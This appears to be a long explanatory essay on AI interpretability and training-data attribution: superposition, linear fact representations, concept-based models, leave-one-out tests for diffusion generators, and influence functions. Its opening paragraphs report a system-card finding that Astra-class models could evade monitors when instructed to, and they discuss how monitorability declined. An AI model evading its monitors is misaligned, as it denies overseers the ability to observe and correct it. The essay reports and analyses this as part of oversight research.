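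OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra-class models could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that this finding comes largely from tests that instruct the model to evade them, and that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. But the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decrease on OpenAI's standard evaluations.

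### Why the cause is hard to identify

A change in the model's design, as well as in its training data or rewards, may have contributed to Astra's decline. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about Astra's reported use of looped transformers, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without producing any text. Several experts Fortune cites worried more about other companies taking the technique further than about its effect on Astra. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the data from that of the design.

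The same problem affects comparisons between the models that Young tested. Young concludes that training method and model family predict disclosure better than size does. Size predicts little, since QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters but scored 56.3% and 81.0% with the Claude judge. The difference could come from the data, the rewards or the design, and labels such as "RL" or "RL+SFT" (reinforcement learning with or without fine-tuning) don't distinguish among them. Most of the models' developers have not published their training data. AI2 has published OLMo's, but the two OLMo models tested differ in both size and version, so their scores of 81.0% and 56.9% don't isolate the effect of data either.

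In another experiment, OpenAI controlled for some of these differences by training models of increasing size, then applying reinforcement learning to each with the same mathematics, science and programming tasks. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one's ability with slightly more compute, while being easier to monitor. But the experiment varied model size and held the reinforcement learning data fixed, so it reveals little about the data's effect.

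Comparing a model with its own earlier version is a better way to isolate the effect of training. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes this comparison for three open models with between 4 and 24 billion parameters, to test whether fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or a form of distillation (learning from a teacher model's output) can improve monitorability. Fine-tuning makes up to four passes through its data and the other methods make one, so the design is better suited to measuring change within each method than to ranking the methods. It also uses a single random seed, so chance could affect the results, as it did with the small arithmetic models.

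## How training data shapes what can be read inside a model

Researchers can compare a model's internals with its training data when both are open. Their results suggest that some things are much easier to find inside a network than others, partly because of how often and in what variety they appeared in the training data.

### Why rare features share directions

A model's activations at each layer form a list of numbers. A list of two numbers corresponds to a point on a flat sheet, and a feature, such as a subject the text discusses, often corresponds to a direction on that sheet. The more a text concerns lymphoma, the further its point lies in the lymphoma direction, and researchers read the feature by measuring that distance.

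Two features can sit at right angles in two dimensions, so neither affects the reading of the other. But suppose a tiny model has to represent five features in the same two dimensions, one each for lymphoma, tax law, opera, cricket and welding. It can space them evenly, 72 degrees apart, but then each feature also shows up in the readings of the others, by an amount equal to the cosine of the angle between the two.

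| Feature | Direction | Reading for a text on lymphoma | Reading for a text on lymphoma and opera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphoma | 0° | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Tax law | 72° | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Opera | 144° | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Cricket | 216° | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Welding | 288° | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When the text covers only lymphoma, the lymphoma reading is clearly the largest, and the model can filter out anything below 0.5. If the text also covers opera, the largest reading is for tax law, which the text never mentions.

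The composition of the training data determines how much a model's predictions suffer when it mixes up subjects that share directions. If each of five subjects appears independently in 2% of texts, only about one text in 260 contains two or more of them, so the model can fit in more features by sharing directions and rarely confuse them. If each appears in half of all texts, 81% of texts contain two or more, and the model would often confuse them.

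When a model represents more features than it has dimensions, the features must share those dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Anthropic researchers demonstrated it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using artificial data and networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the networks represented only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was rarely active, they represented all five, arranged like the points of a pentagon. Features that are rare in the training data can therefore share dimensions with little interference, but this sharing makes them harder for people to separate.

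### Common facts have a simpler form

Frequency is also linked to how simply a model stores facts. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined about two dozen kinds of fact, such as countries' capitals and people's mothers. For each kind, they tried to replace most of the model's computation with one linear formula:

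o ≈ W × s + b

For the fact that Miles Davis plays the trumpet, s is the model's activity in a middle layer at the name "Miles Davis", and o is its activity just before it predicts "trumpet". The same W and b have to work for every musician. The researchers estimated W and b from eight examples, then used the formula to edit the model's activity to try to make it predict, for example, that Davis plays the guitar. The causality score is the share of edits that worked.

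They then counted how often the two halves of each fact appeared together in the training data of two OLMo models and an older open model, GPT-J. Causality scores correlated more strongly with these counts (0.82) than with counts of either half alone. On average, scores passed 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. Relations that were common enough reached high scores early in training.

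Merullo and colleagues measured the data but did not change it, so they can't rule out other differences between common and rare facts as the cause. For instance, countries and capitals may appear in more varied sentences than stars and constellations. Results from early in training show that a long training run isn't necessary, but the same relations tended to be common throughout training.

A model can also answer correctly about a relation that it doesn't represent in a simple linear form. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but its causality score for this relation was only 44%. Stars and their constellations appeared together about 21 times on average in the training data. A researcher who found no simple representation would be wrong to conclude that the model couldn't give the right answer.

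A model's internal representations can also be used to estimate roughly how often a term appeared in its training data. Merullo and colleagues built a predictor of term frequency from measurements of OLMo's representations, then applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a predictor that used only the model's confidence and accuracy. Individual estimates could be far off. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times in GPT-J's data, but the predictor estimated 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's. This method may give outsiders a rough idea of what a company trained on, provided they can inspect the model.

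### When the data fits two rules

The hospital chatbot learned from letters in which the letterhead and the symptoms both indicated lymphoma, so the data did not determine which it should use. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied a grammatical version of this problem in *Sometimes I am a Tree*. They trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions, using only examples that fitted two rules. In one example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this right by moving the first auxiliary verb, which is a shortcut, or by moving the main clause's auxiliary, which is the correct English rule.

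The two rules give different results on the test sentences. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the shortcut gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

The researchers also trained the models to copy statements, and varied how many had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in statements about "the unicorn that doesn't sing". Across 50 random seeds, no model trained without such statements learned the correct rule. When all the copied statements had this structure, most models learned the rule, even though they had never seen such a statement turned into a question. All the models scored 100% on new examples that fitted both rules, so an ordinary accuracy test could not have shown which rule a model had learned.

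When the training data mixed sentence types, chance also affected the result. Some models kept switching between the rules during training. Those that settled scored either 100% or 0% on the test sentences, and some mixtures produced models of both kinds. An accurate explanation of one model could therefore be false for another trained on the same mixture.

Qin and colleagues then held the number of examples fixed and varied how many different sentence structures the copied statements had. With fewer than five structures, the models memorised them and did not apply the rule to new ones. With between 5 and 20, their behaviour on the test sentences was unstable. With 50 or more, they reliably learned the correct rule.

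However, when 99% of the copied statements favoured the shortcut, greater variety in the other 1% made the models follow it more consistently. Similarly, adding more kinds of referral letter might not help the hospital much if nearly all the letters still paired the cancer centre's letterhead with lymphoma.

These models had a vocabulary of 72 words, and the main experiments tested their outputs rather than their internals. Those experiments show which rule a model's behaviour fits, but not how the network carries it out.

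### Tracing one component to its training examples

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) started from a known component and looked for the training examples that helped form it. They mainly studied induction heads, small parts of a network that continue repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Doctor Okafor" and "Doctor" appears again, an induction head raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next.

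The method has three steps:

1. Choose a head and measure how strongly it promotes the right continuation in artificial sequences that repeat a random block.
2. Estimate how much extra weight on each training example would change that measurement, using an influence function restricted to the head's own parameters.
3. Remove or duplicate the highest-scoring examples, retrain the model, and compare the result with the same change to random examples.

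They did this for four models from the open Pythia family, with 14 to 160 million parameters. In the smallest, they scored 1,024,000 examples from the thousand training steps in which the head emerged, and selected the top 100,000. Removing the selected examples delayed or weakened the head, while duplicating them made it form sooner. Doing the same with random examples had little effect. The researchers got similar results for heads that attend to the previous word.

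The selected examples affected how quickly the head formed more than whether it formed, so Chen and colleagues go too far in calling them necessary for the head to develop. With or without them, the models eventually reached similar scores. The head's score still rose even when the researchers blocked learning from 95% of the examples during the period when it normally forms.

Many of the most influential examples looked like junk, such as XML files full of repeated tags, database entries, and one text that repeated the letters "Aczg" over and over. Developers usually try to remove such text to improve data quality, but it gives a model practice at continuing patterns. Repetition explained only part of the influence, since adding other examples with the same repeated word pairs and triples had a smaller effect than adding the selected ones.

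The researchers also had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, describe the patterns in the top 2,000 examples and write programs to generate more text containing them. Adding this artificial text raised the induction score by 10% to 16% in all four models, including from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest. Patterns from the 14-million-parameter model raised the 160-million-parameter model's score from 0.508 to 0.558, while the larger model's own patterns raised it only to 0.521. Artificial text worked better than real examples in small amounts but worse at 100,000 examples, perhaps because it was less varied.

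Changing the induction heads also changed how much the models benefited from earlier text when predicting later words. Chen and colleagues treat this as causal evidence that the heads support this ability, but allow that something else may be involved. Repetitive text may also teach a model other ways to use earlier words, and changing the data can't separate that effect from the effect of the heads.

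It is uncertain how well the method would work on large models. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads weakened after a change to the data while others strengthened, so an explanation based on one head could miss another that takes its place. The researchers also applied the scoring step to OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but retraining them was too expensive, so they could only inspect the top-scoring examples.

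### The data used to train the tool

A sparse autoencoder, the usual tool for separating features in superposition, has training data of its own. Researchers record a model's activations on a collection of text, then train the autoencoder to rebuild each activation h from a few active features. In a standard version, training minimises

(squared error in rebuilding h) + λ × (sum of feature strengths)

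The second term keeps most features switched off, and a larger λ switches off more of them. The autoencoder learns only from the recorded activations, so it can't learn a pattern that never occurs in them. If the hospital trained one on encyclopaedia articles, it would probably get features for cancers and symptoms but none for the cancer centre's letterhead. Someone using it to inspect the chatbot could then miss the letterhead's effect on the chatbot's activity, and so miss the real reason for the lymphoma suggestion.

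It would be better to record activations on the letters the chatbot receives in use than on text it has written. Its own text would keep out subjects it never discusses, but would still lack letterheads, because the chatbot writes diagnoses.

Two autoencoders trained on the same data may learn different features if their random seeds differ, and Barez and colleagues list this instability among the tool's known problems. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a June 2026 technical report from the start-up Guide Labs, cites a study by Korznikov and colleagues in which different seeds produced different sets of features. In the same study, partly random autoencoders could match fully trained ones on some tests of detecting concepts and editing a model's behaviour. Guide Labs sells an alternative, so it has an interest in stressing these weaknesses. If the findings hold up, a list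 of features is only one possible description of a model, and its readable labels are not enough to show that the model relies on those features. Explainers trained to describe such features, like those of Li and colleagues, would have the same problem.

### Building concepts into the training data

Guide Labs instead chooses the concepts before training. In February 2026, it released a model with 8 billion parameters. The company's *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents the model as the first that can trace any word it generates to its prompt, to human-readable concepts and to its training data. In June, the company gave invited users access to a platform for exploring the model's outputs, according to its *Introducing Clarity* (2026).

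To label the training text, the company split 6.6 million sample documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each passage with its subject, purpose and tone. Software then grouped the roughly 14 million different tags into about 33,000 concepts. For example, "car failure" and "vehicle complaints" both came under "Vehicle Failures". The company then trained another model to label the full training collection of more than a trillion tokens.

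Guide Labs checked the tags mainly with another language model, which rated 97.5% of them at least 2 out of 5 for relevance to their passages. A score of 2 means the subject is minimally present. People rated tags for a sample of just 50 passages, and their scores were slightly higher than the language model's.

During training, the model learned to match its internal concepts to these labels. A layer near the end adds up their contributions to the score of each possible next word:

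score of a word = sum of concept contributions + remainder

The score of a word such as "orbit" is the sum of contributions from individual concepts, plus a remainder that covers whatever the concepts miss. If "Astronomy" contributes 2 points, removing that contribution lowers the score by exactly 2. Some concepts have no human label because the model discovered them during training. A user can suppress a concept to change the output without retraining the model.

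Although the sum is exact, a concept's label may leave out some of what the concept represents. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The breakdown would correctly show how much the concept contributed, but not that gender was involved. In the hospital chatbot, a concept labelled "oncology" might respond to the letterhead as well as to symptoms. The breakdown also starts near the end of the network, so it doesn't explain how the earlier layers activated the concept.

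A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises a different objection, that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The design partly addresses this, because the concepts' contributions do enter the final score. But even if the contributions add up correctly to that score, the labels may not describe what the model used.

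In March, Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) described tracing an output to specific training documents "that shaped it". The June technical report claims only that the model retrieves passages that it represents similarly to its output. Guide Labs states that this does not establish that the passages influenced the output.

Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison doesn't isolate the concepts' effect on performance, because the models also differ in data, design and amount of training. The company's experiments with smaller models are more informative because it trained them with and without the concept layer. It found a small loss of efficiency that did not grow with scale. It also reports that larger models predicted the concepts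 more accurately and relied less on the remainder.

Outsiders can run the model. In *Can You See What's Inside?*, Morishige describes running it on a desktop machine at the technology company Classmethod. But the released package, which Guide Labs describes as inference-only, does not include the training code, so it is hard for outsiders to retrain the model with different labels and see whether its explanations change.

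## Removing training data to see what changes

Guide Labs can retrieve training passages that resemble an output. To find out whether a passage influenced the output, researchers would have to measure the passage's leave-one-out effect by removing it from the training data, retraining the model and comparing the outputs.

For an image generator, the comparison starts from random noise, which the generator turns into a picture. Suppose it produces picture y after training on a full collection. After training on everything except image s, it produces picture y_s from the same noise and the same prompt. Then

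effect of s on y = distance between y and y_s

Removing training data and checking whether the output changes is the usual standard for attribution because it matches an everyday test of cause: a dropped match caused a fire if there would have been no fire without it. *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026) defines attribution this way and cites the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 account of causation. Unlike resemblance, the test can also show that the generator would have produced the same output without a particular training image.

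Retraining a model without each image in turn takes a lot of computation. A collection of 50,000 images requires 50,001 models, one trained on everything and one for each image left out. At a day per model, a single machine would need about 137 years. Researchers often use influence functions to estimate the effect without retraining, but Dai and Gifford (2023) rejected approximations in *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, an early version of this work, partly because nobody had established a good benchmark for checking them on diffusion models.

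Even exact retraining is an imperfect standard. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that its results are sensitive to chance, and that removing examples one at a time can miss what they do as a group. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) got different results when they repeated a stretch of training from the same starting point, with the same data in the same order. They attribute the differences to small variations that arise when many processors share the work.

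### Switching off parts of a generator

Zheng Dai and David Gifford, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), avoid retraining by building a generator from parts that they can switch off, a method Dai and Gifford (2024) describe in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*. Take a small generator with ten components, each a diffusion model in its own right. The method has four steps:

1. Assign each training image to five of the ten components, giving every image a different set of five.
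2. Train each component separately, using only the images assigned to it.
3. To generate a picture, start from random noise. At each step, average the ten components' predictions of the noise to remove.
4. To see the picture without a particular image's influence, switch off the five components trained on that image and generate again from the same noise with the other five.

The number of different sets of five is

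10! / (5! × 5!) = 252

so ten training runs can do the work of 253. The next table shows what happens to three images when the researchers remove image A.

| Image | Components trained on it | Still active after removing A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | None |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 6 |
| C | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |

Another image would disappear along with A only if it had the same five components, which the first step rules out. The number of possible sets also grows quickly with the number of components. Most of the generators in the 2024 preprint had 22 components, enough to give each of 705,432 images a different set of 11.

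The removal is exact in that none of the remaining components trained on A. But it isn't quite the same as retraining without A, because it also changes the weight of other images. B contributed to five of the original ten components but only one of the remaining five, while C contributed to all five that remain. Some of the change in the picture may therefore have nothing to do with A. This makes a small change more convincing evidence than a large one. If removing half the generator barely changes the picture, the picture probably didn't depend on A.

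The method also requires purpose-built generators, which Dai and Gifford call diffusion ensembles. These ensembles produce images about as good as those from ordinary diffusion models trained on the same data, though blurrier when the dataset is small.

### How the effect shrinks as the training set grows

In their 2026 paper in *Nature Communications*, Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, which included handwritten digits, clothing, celebrities' faces and works of art. They then generated 25 to 100 images from each ensemble and removed each unit of training data in turn. A unit was one image in 16 ensembles, every photograph of one person in six, and every work by one artist in two.

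For each picture, they recorded the largest change that any removal caused, which they call the picture's counterfactual radius. A small radius means that no single unit mattered much. They measured the change pixel by pixel and with OpenCLIP, a model that compares what pictures depict.

The average radius fell as the number of training images N rose, roughly following a power law with fitted constants a and b:

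average radius ≈ a / N^b

Under such a law, every tenfold increase in N divides the radius by the same factor. The fit was fairly close for pixel distances (R² = 0.85, where 1 is perfect) and looser for OpenCLIP distances (0.59). Dai and Gifford call the decline attribution decay. In the 2024 preprint, the trend was not statistically significant for two of the five distance measures, but the later paper reports significant declines for all four of its measures.

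The radius fell for single images, people and artists. The evidence is thinnest for artists because it comes from only two ensembles, one trained on 1,336 artworks and the other on 50,000. The smaller collection was made up of faces in art and the larger of art in general, so the subject matter changed along with the size.

The decline might have come from the ensembles rather than the data. The components may agree more as training sets grow, so switching half of them off would matter less. To check, the researchers trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on handwritten digits, covering every possible removal of one image from a set of 256 and from a set of 1,024. The radius was again significantly smaller for the larger set. This is good evidence that the effect is real, but only for training sets far smaller than those where the ensembles' pictures became hardest to trace.

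Removing one image might also have less effect in a larger collection because the image is a smaller share of it. To keep the share the same, the researchers divided the digits into 96 groups and removed one group at a time. Each group had two or three images in the smallest training set and about 85 in the largest, yet removing a group from the largest set changed the pictures less. The effect of removal also declined as the training set grew in ensembles that took text prompts and in ensembles that processed every image the same number of times.

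Of 3,731 pictures that one ensemble generated, 14 stayed the same whichever unit of training data the researchers removed. According to the preprint, each unit in that experiment was a random group of images, about 316 on average. The researchers had trained the ensemble on digits whose pixels were either black or white, so that two pictures could be exactly identical.

Attribution decay undermines the obvious way of explaining a generated picture, which is to show the most similar training image. In the ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks, the closest match to one generated picture was *Man in Prayer*, a painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing Campin's works from the training data changed the generated picture considerably. In the ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest match to another generated picture was a view of Castel Gandolfo by Thomas Jones, but removing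 all of Jones's works left the generated picture largely unchanged.

Dai and Gifford estimated how often such matches are wrong. If a picture's closest match is still the Jones painting after the generator has lost all of Jones's works, the original match can't have been the cause. Some matches change by chance whatever the researchers remove, so they adjust for this:

false attribution rate = p₁ / p₂

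Here p₁ is how often the match stays the same when the matched unit is removed, and p₂ is how often it does when a different, randomly chosen unit is removed. If p₁ were 60% and p₂ were 80%, the estimated rate would be 75%. In two series of 62 ensembles, one trained on digits and the other on clothing, the rate rose almost without interruption as the training sets grew.

### Redundant and duplicated images

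The false attribution rate rose at different speeds for digits and clothing, so the composition of the data matters as well as its size. Dai and Gifford suspect that attribution decay comes from redundancy. If thousands of photographs show how light falls on a cheek, a generator trained without any one of them can still draw the cheek the same way. An image that supplies something no other image has should be easier to trace. Dai and Gifford haven't tested this by varying the redundancy of a dataset while keeping its size fixed.

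A generator can memorise an image that has many exact duplicates in its training data. In 2023, researchers extracted near-identical copies of training images from models trained on about a billion images. Such copies are rare (around one output in a million, according to Dai and Gifford), but they show that some outputs can be traced to training images even when the training set is large. A later survey that Dai and Gifford cite describes removing duplicates as a way to reduce memorisation.

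Whether a memorised picture passes the leave-one-out test depends on what is removed as one unit. Suppose a photograph appears on forty websites and the generator reproduces it. Removing one copy would probably change nothing, because the generator would still have trained on the other thirty-nine. Removing all forty would probably stop the generator from reproducing it. Grouping images by artist solves this problem only if the artist's group also includes the unlabelled copies.

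Removing duplicates would leave fewer memorised pictures, which are the easiest to trace by eye. But Dai and Gifford expect that it might make other outputs easier to attribute, since the remaining training images would have fewer substitutes.

### Whether no change means no responsibility

The leave-one-out test can miss the combined effect of many similar examples, such as the hospital's referral letters. Suppose 500 letters on the cancer centre's letterhead concern lymphoma. If the developers remove any one of them and retrain, the chatbot will still suggest lymphoma, so by this test none of the 500 letters affected the suggestion. But the suggestion may change if they remove all 500, and the doctor needs to know about the effect of the whole group.

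MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) reports Dai's argument that if removing any single training item leaves a picture unchanged, it makes little sense to attribute the picture to any one of them. That seems right, but the items may still be responsible together. A motion that passes by 60 votes to 40 would have passed without any one of its supporters, yet together they were responsible for the result. *Diffusing the Creator* (2023) takes a similar view, in which collectives create generated works and credit comes in degrees.

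The paper's legal suggestion is more doubtful. Dai and Gifford write that unattributability ostensibly refutes "access", an element of copyright infringement. But a generator trained on a painting did have access to it. The experiment shows only that the generator would have made much the same picture without training on it. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that technologists and courts will need other ways to assess copying if attribution fails for the models that matter.

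Removing a large enough group of training examples would change the output, since a generator with no training data can't produce anything recognisable. In the preprint, removing every image of one digit or one type of garment generally made the generator produce that class less often, whether the researchers switched off components or retrained. Nobody knows how large a group has to be to change the output, but Dai and Gifford's results suggest that it would have to be larger than one artist's work, at least in big collections. A useful explanation might then name a genre or a museum's archive. However, Dai and Gifford did not test combinations of artists, and it is not known whether groups that are meaningful to readers also affect the output.

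Applying the results to commercial generators requires a long extrapolation. The largest ensemble was trained on 162,770 images, while some commercial models are trained on about a billion. The preprint extends its trend line to 100 million images and predicts changes too small to notice, but it has no measurements near that size. The trend also describes averages, and individual prompts may differ. A prompt that names a little-known painter, for example, might make the generator depend on a handful of works. The tests with text prompts used only celebrity faces, so they provide little evidence about such cases.

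MIT says the question is open for language models. Dai and Gifford expect similar decay in other kinds of model because they think redundancy is a property of the data. Nobody has yet run their test on text, but researchers have removed whole categories of sentences and documents from language models' training data.

### Grammar without direct examples

*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes a method called filtered corpus training. The researchers remove every sentence that contains a particular construction, train a model on the rest, and test whether it still follows the rule for that construction. The tests use pairs such as "I'm not playing anymore" and "I'm playing anymore". A model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing would score 50%.

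Patil and colleagues applied the method to a Wikipedia collection of 83 million words. Their models lost relatively little accuracy, and they concluded that language models can learn a rule from indirect evidence, meaning related sentences that don't contain the construction. This agrees with the finding by Qin's group that small models learned to form questions correctly from statements they had only copied. The result also limits explanations based on training data, because a model may have learned a construction from sentences that don't contain it.

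Accuracy can also fall only slightly because the model had barely learned the rule from the full collection, so removing examples can't lower its score much. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), new models trained on the full collection averaged only 55.4% and 59.1% on two of the grammatical tests. Scores on those two tests also varied by about eight points (one standard deviation) among five models trained on the same text, so small differences may be due to chance.

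Sindlinger and colleagues found much larger losses in accuracy with more text. They trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without examples of four grammatical phenomena. One was the use of words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative. Filtering lowered accuracy on these words by 16 points with 68 million tokens and by 32 points, from 86% to 54%, with 5.6 billion, although this test had only 100 sentence pairs. On questions such as "Which girls ran?", filtering lowered accuracy from 58.7% to 44.5% at the largest training size.

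The effect of removing a whole category therefore grew with the training set, while the effect of removing a single image shrank. These results are compatible because a model trained on more text learns the rule better, so removing every example has a larger effect, but each individual example has more substitutes.

Other experiments give mixed results on how much models can learn from indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues cite one in which models trained without phrases like "a beautiful five days" still accepted them, apparently because related phrases remained in the training data. In another, researchers inserted invented words into the training text. The models learned how to use a word from direct examples such as "<w> loves herself", where <w> stands for the invented word, but not from indirect ones.

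### Facts without their documents

Nadkarni and colleagues did a similar experiment with facts, using OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They chose facts that a model had just learned, such as Paris being the capital of France, and went back to a copy of the model saved shortly before it learned them. They replaced some of the documents that came next in training, repeated that stretch of training, and tested the model again. Starting from saved copies let them repeat each experiment five times without training whole models.

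Replacing every document in that stretch that mentioned both Paris and France lowered accuracy on such facts, but the models still scored 31 to 67 points higher than they would have by always choosing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name stopped the learning completely, though this meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case. Moving documents that mentioned both names to an earlier point made the models learn the facts sooner.

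Documents that state both halves of a fact therefore help a model learn it but aren't the only cause. Showing these documents to explain why the model said "Paris" would be partly faithful. The model might also have learned the fact from earlier documents, or from chains of documents that connect the two names indirectly. Nadkarni and colleagues point out that something can be a cause without being the only one, and even if removing it doesn't completely change the answer.

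They also changed the composition of the text without removing any documents. The models were better at working out whom a pronoun referred to when its gender fitted the stereotype for a profession. Swapping the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned those professions reduced the gap.

When researchers remove a lot of text, a model may do worse simply because it has less to learn from. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued training an English model on Persian text, then tested it in Persian on 500 facts. Each question offered five similar answers. To control for the loss of text, in one version they removed random sentences that mentioned none of the people, places or things in the facts.

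| Persian training text | Right answers in Persian (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0 |
| Full text | 46.6 |
| Random sentences removed | 47.2 |
| Sentences naming both subject and answer removed | 40.0 |
| All sentences naming the subject removed | 32.4 |
| Sentences naming the subject replaced with neutral ones | 28.0 |

Removing 7.8% of the text at random made no real difference, but removing a similar amount that mentioned the subjects lowered the model's score by 14 points, so the loss depended on which sentences were removed rather than how many. The last row is surprising because the neutral sentences kept the subjects' names in the text. Oji and colleagues suggest that repeating a name in empty sentences may have weakened what the model had learned about it in English, or that the repetition itself may have done harm.

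English text could make up for some of the missing Persian. After the researchers had removed every Persian sentence about the subjects, the model correctly answered, in Persian, 39.9% of the questions it could answer in English and 24.4% of those it couldn't. It did best on subjects that appeared often in the English text. A Persian answer may therefore come from text in another language, which a search of the Persian training data would miss.

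Sindlinger and colleagues had more trouble removing facts. They filtered out sentences that named both halves of a fact, along with many that named only one, but accuracy fell by less than four points. They kept sentences that named only one half if it was a very common name such as France, because removing them would have deleted too much of the text. Some answers improved, because removing evidence for one fact can change the answer to a question about another. Without "Warsaw" in the training data, a model that had got the capital of the Czech Republic wrong could choose Prague, because a competing answer was gone.

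*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) takes removal furthest, replacing the names of people, places and other entities with placeholders throughout the training text. It compares each model trained this way with one of the same design trained on the same text with the names left in. The aim is for the model to take facts from a document supplied with the question instead of recalling them. If that works, a reader could check an answer against that document instead of tracing it through billions of words of training data.

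## Estimating the influence of a training example without retraining

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from the trained model. The idea comes from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

### From a small change in weight to a change in loss

The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts a training example z. The goal of training is to find the parameters θ* that minimize the average loss over all n examples.

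The derivation has three steps. First, lower the weight of z by a small amount ε, so that the quantity to minimise becomes

average loss − ε × L(z, θ)

Setting ε to 1/n would remove z completely.

Second, find how the best parameters shift. At a minimum the slope is zero. Writing ∇ for the gradient, which is the list of slopes with respect to each parameter,

∇(average loss) − ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

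dθ/dε = H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Here H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves around θ*.

Third, multiply that shift by the slope of the loss on the output q:

influence of z on q = ∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Dividing by n gives the estimated change in the loss on q if z were removed.

The last factor, ∇L(z, θ*), gives the direction and strength of z's pull on the parameters. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ converts that pull into a change in the parameters. The same pull produces a smaller change in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving the parameters in those directions would quickly raise the loss over the training data as a whole. The first factor measures how much the change in the parameters affects the output.

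A positive score means that removing z would raise the loss on q and make the output less likely, so z supported the output. Sindlinger and colleagues use this sign convention. Koh and Liang's original formula has a minus sign because they considered the effect of giving z more weight rather than removing it.

### The formula applied to three numbers

Suppose a model has one parameter θ and trains on the numbers 1, 2 and 9, with the loss ½(θ − x)² for each number x. The best θ is the mean, 4. At that point the gradient for 9 is 4 − 9 = −5 and the curvature H is 1, so the estimated shift from removing 9 is

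(1/3) × (1/1) × (−5) = −1.67

The formula therefore predicts that the mean will fall from 4 to 2.33. The mean of 1 and 2 is actually 1.5.

The estimate is wrong because it treats a curve as a straight line. When the weight of 9 falls by ε, the best θ is (4 − 9ε) / (1 − ε). The slope of this curve is −5 at the start and −11.25 when 9 is fully removed, but the formula uses −5 throughout. For a mean, the exact shift is always n/(n − 1) times the estimate, so it is 50% larger with three numbers but only about one part in a million larger with a million numbers.

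In the same example, if the output is 8, its gradient is 4 − 8 = −4, and the influence of 9 on it is (−4) × (−5) = 20. The positive sign means that training on 9 helped the model predict 8. If the output is 0, its gradient is 4 − 0 = 4, and the influence is 4 × (−5) = −20, which means that training on 9 made the model worse at predicting 0.

### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with 100 million parameters, the Hessian has 10 quadrillion entries, far too many to store or invert. Each training example also has a gradient of 100 million numbers. Researchers often shorten the gradients with a random projection, which roughly preserves how similar any two are. They can then store one short gradient per example and reuse it for every output. Methods differ mainly in what they use in place of the Hessian.

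Gradient similarity compares the two gradients directly, ignoring curvature. It requires the least computation of these options, but it can give a high score to an example whose gradient points in a direction in which the rest of the data tightly constrains the parameters.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, a method for searching the full training text of an 8-billion-parameter model, about 160 billion tokens. TrackStar compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers and estimates the curvature from how these numbers vary together across examples. Chang and colleagues found that the top results often just copied the question's template, so they added gradients from the questions to the curvature estimate to give less weight to what the questions had in common.

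TrackStar's scores depend partly on which other questions the researchers ask. Its estimate of the curvature is also rough, because it uses gradients for the text that appeared in training. Gradients for text sampled from the model's predictions would approximate the Hessian more closely.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) uses the model's own predictions to estimate curvature. It keeps the calculation manageable by assuming that different layers don't interact and that, within a layer, the inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at the outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature table would have a trillion entries. Under these assumptions, two tables of a million entries each are enough.

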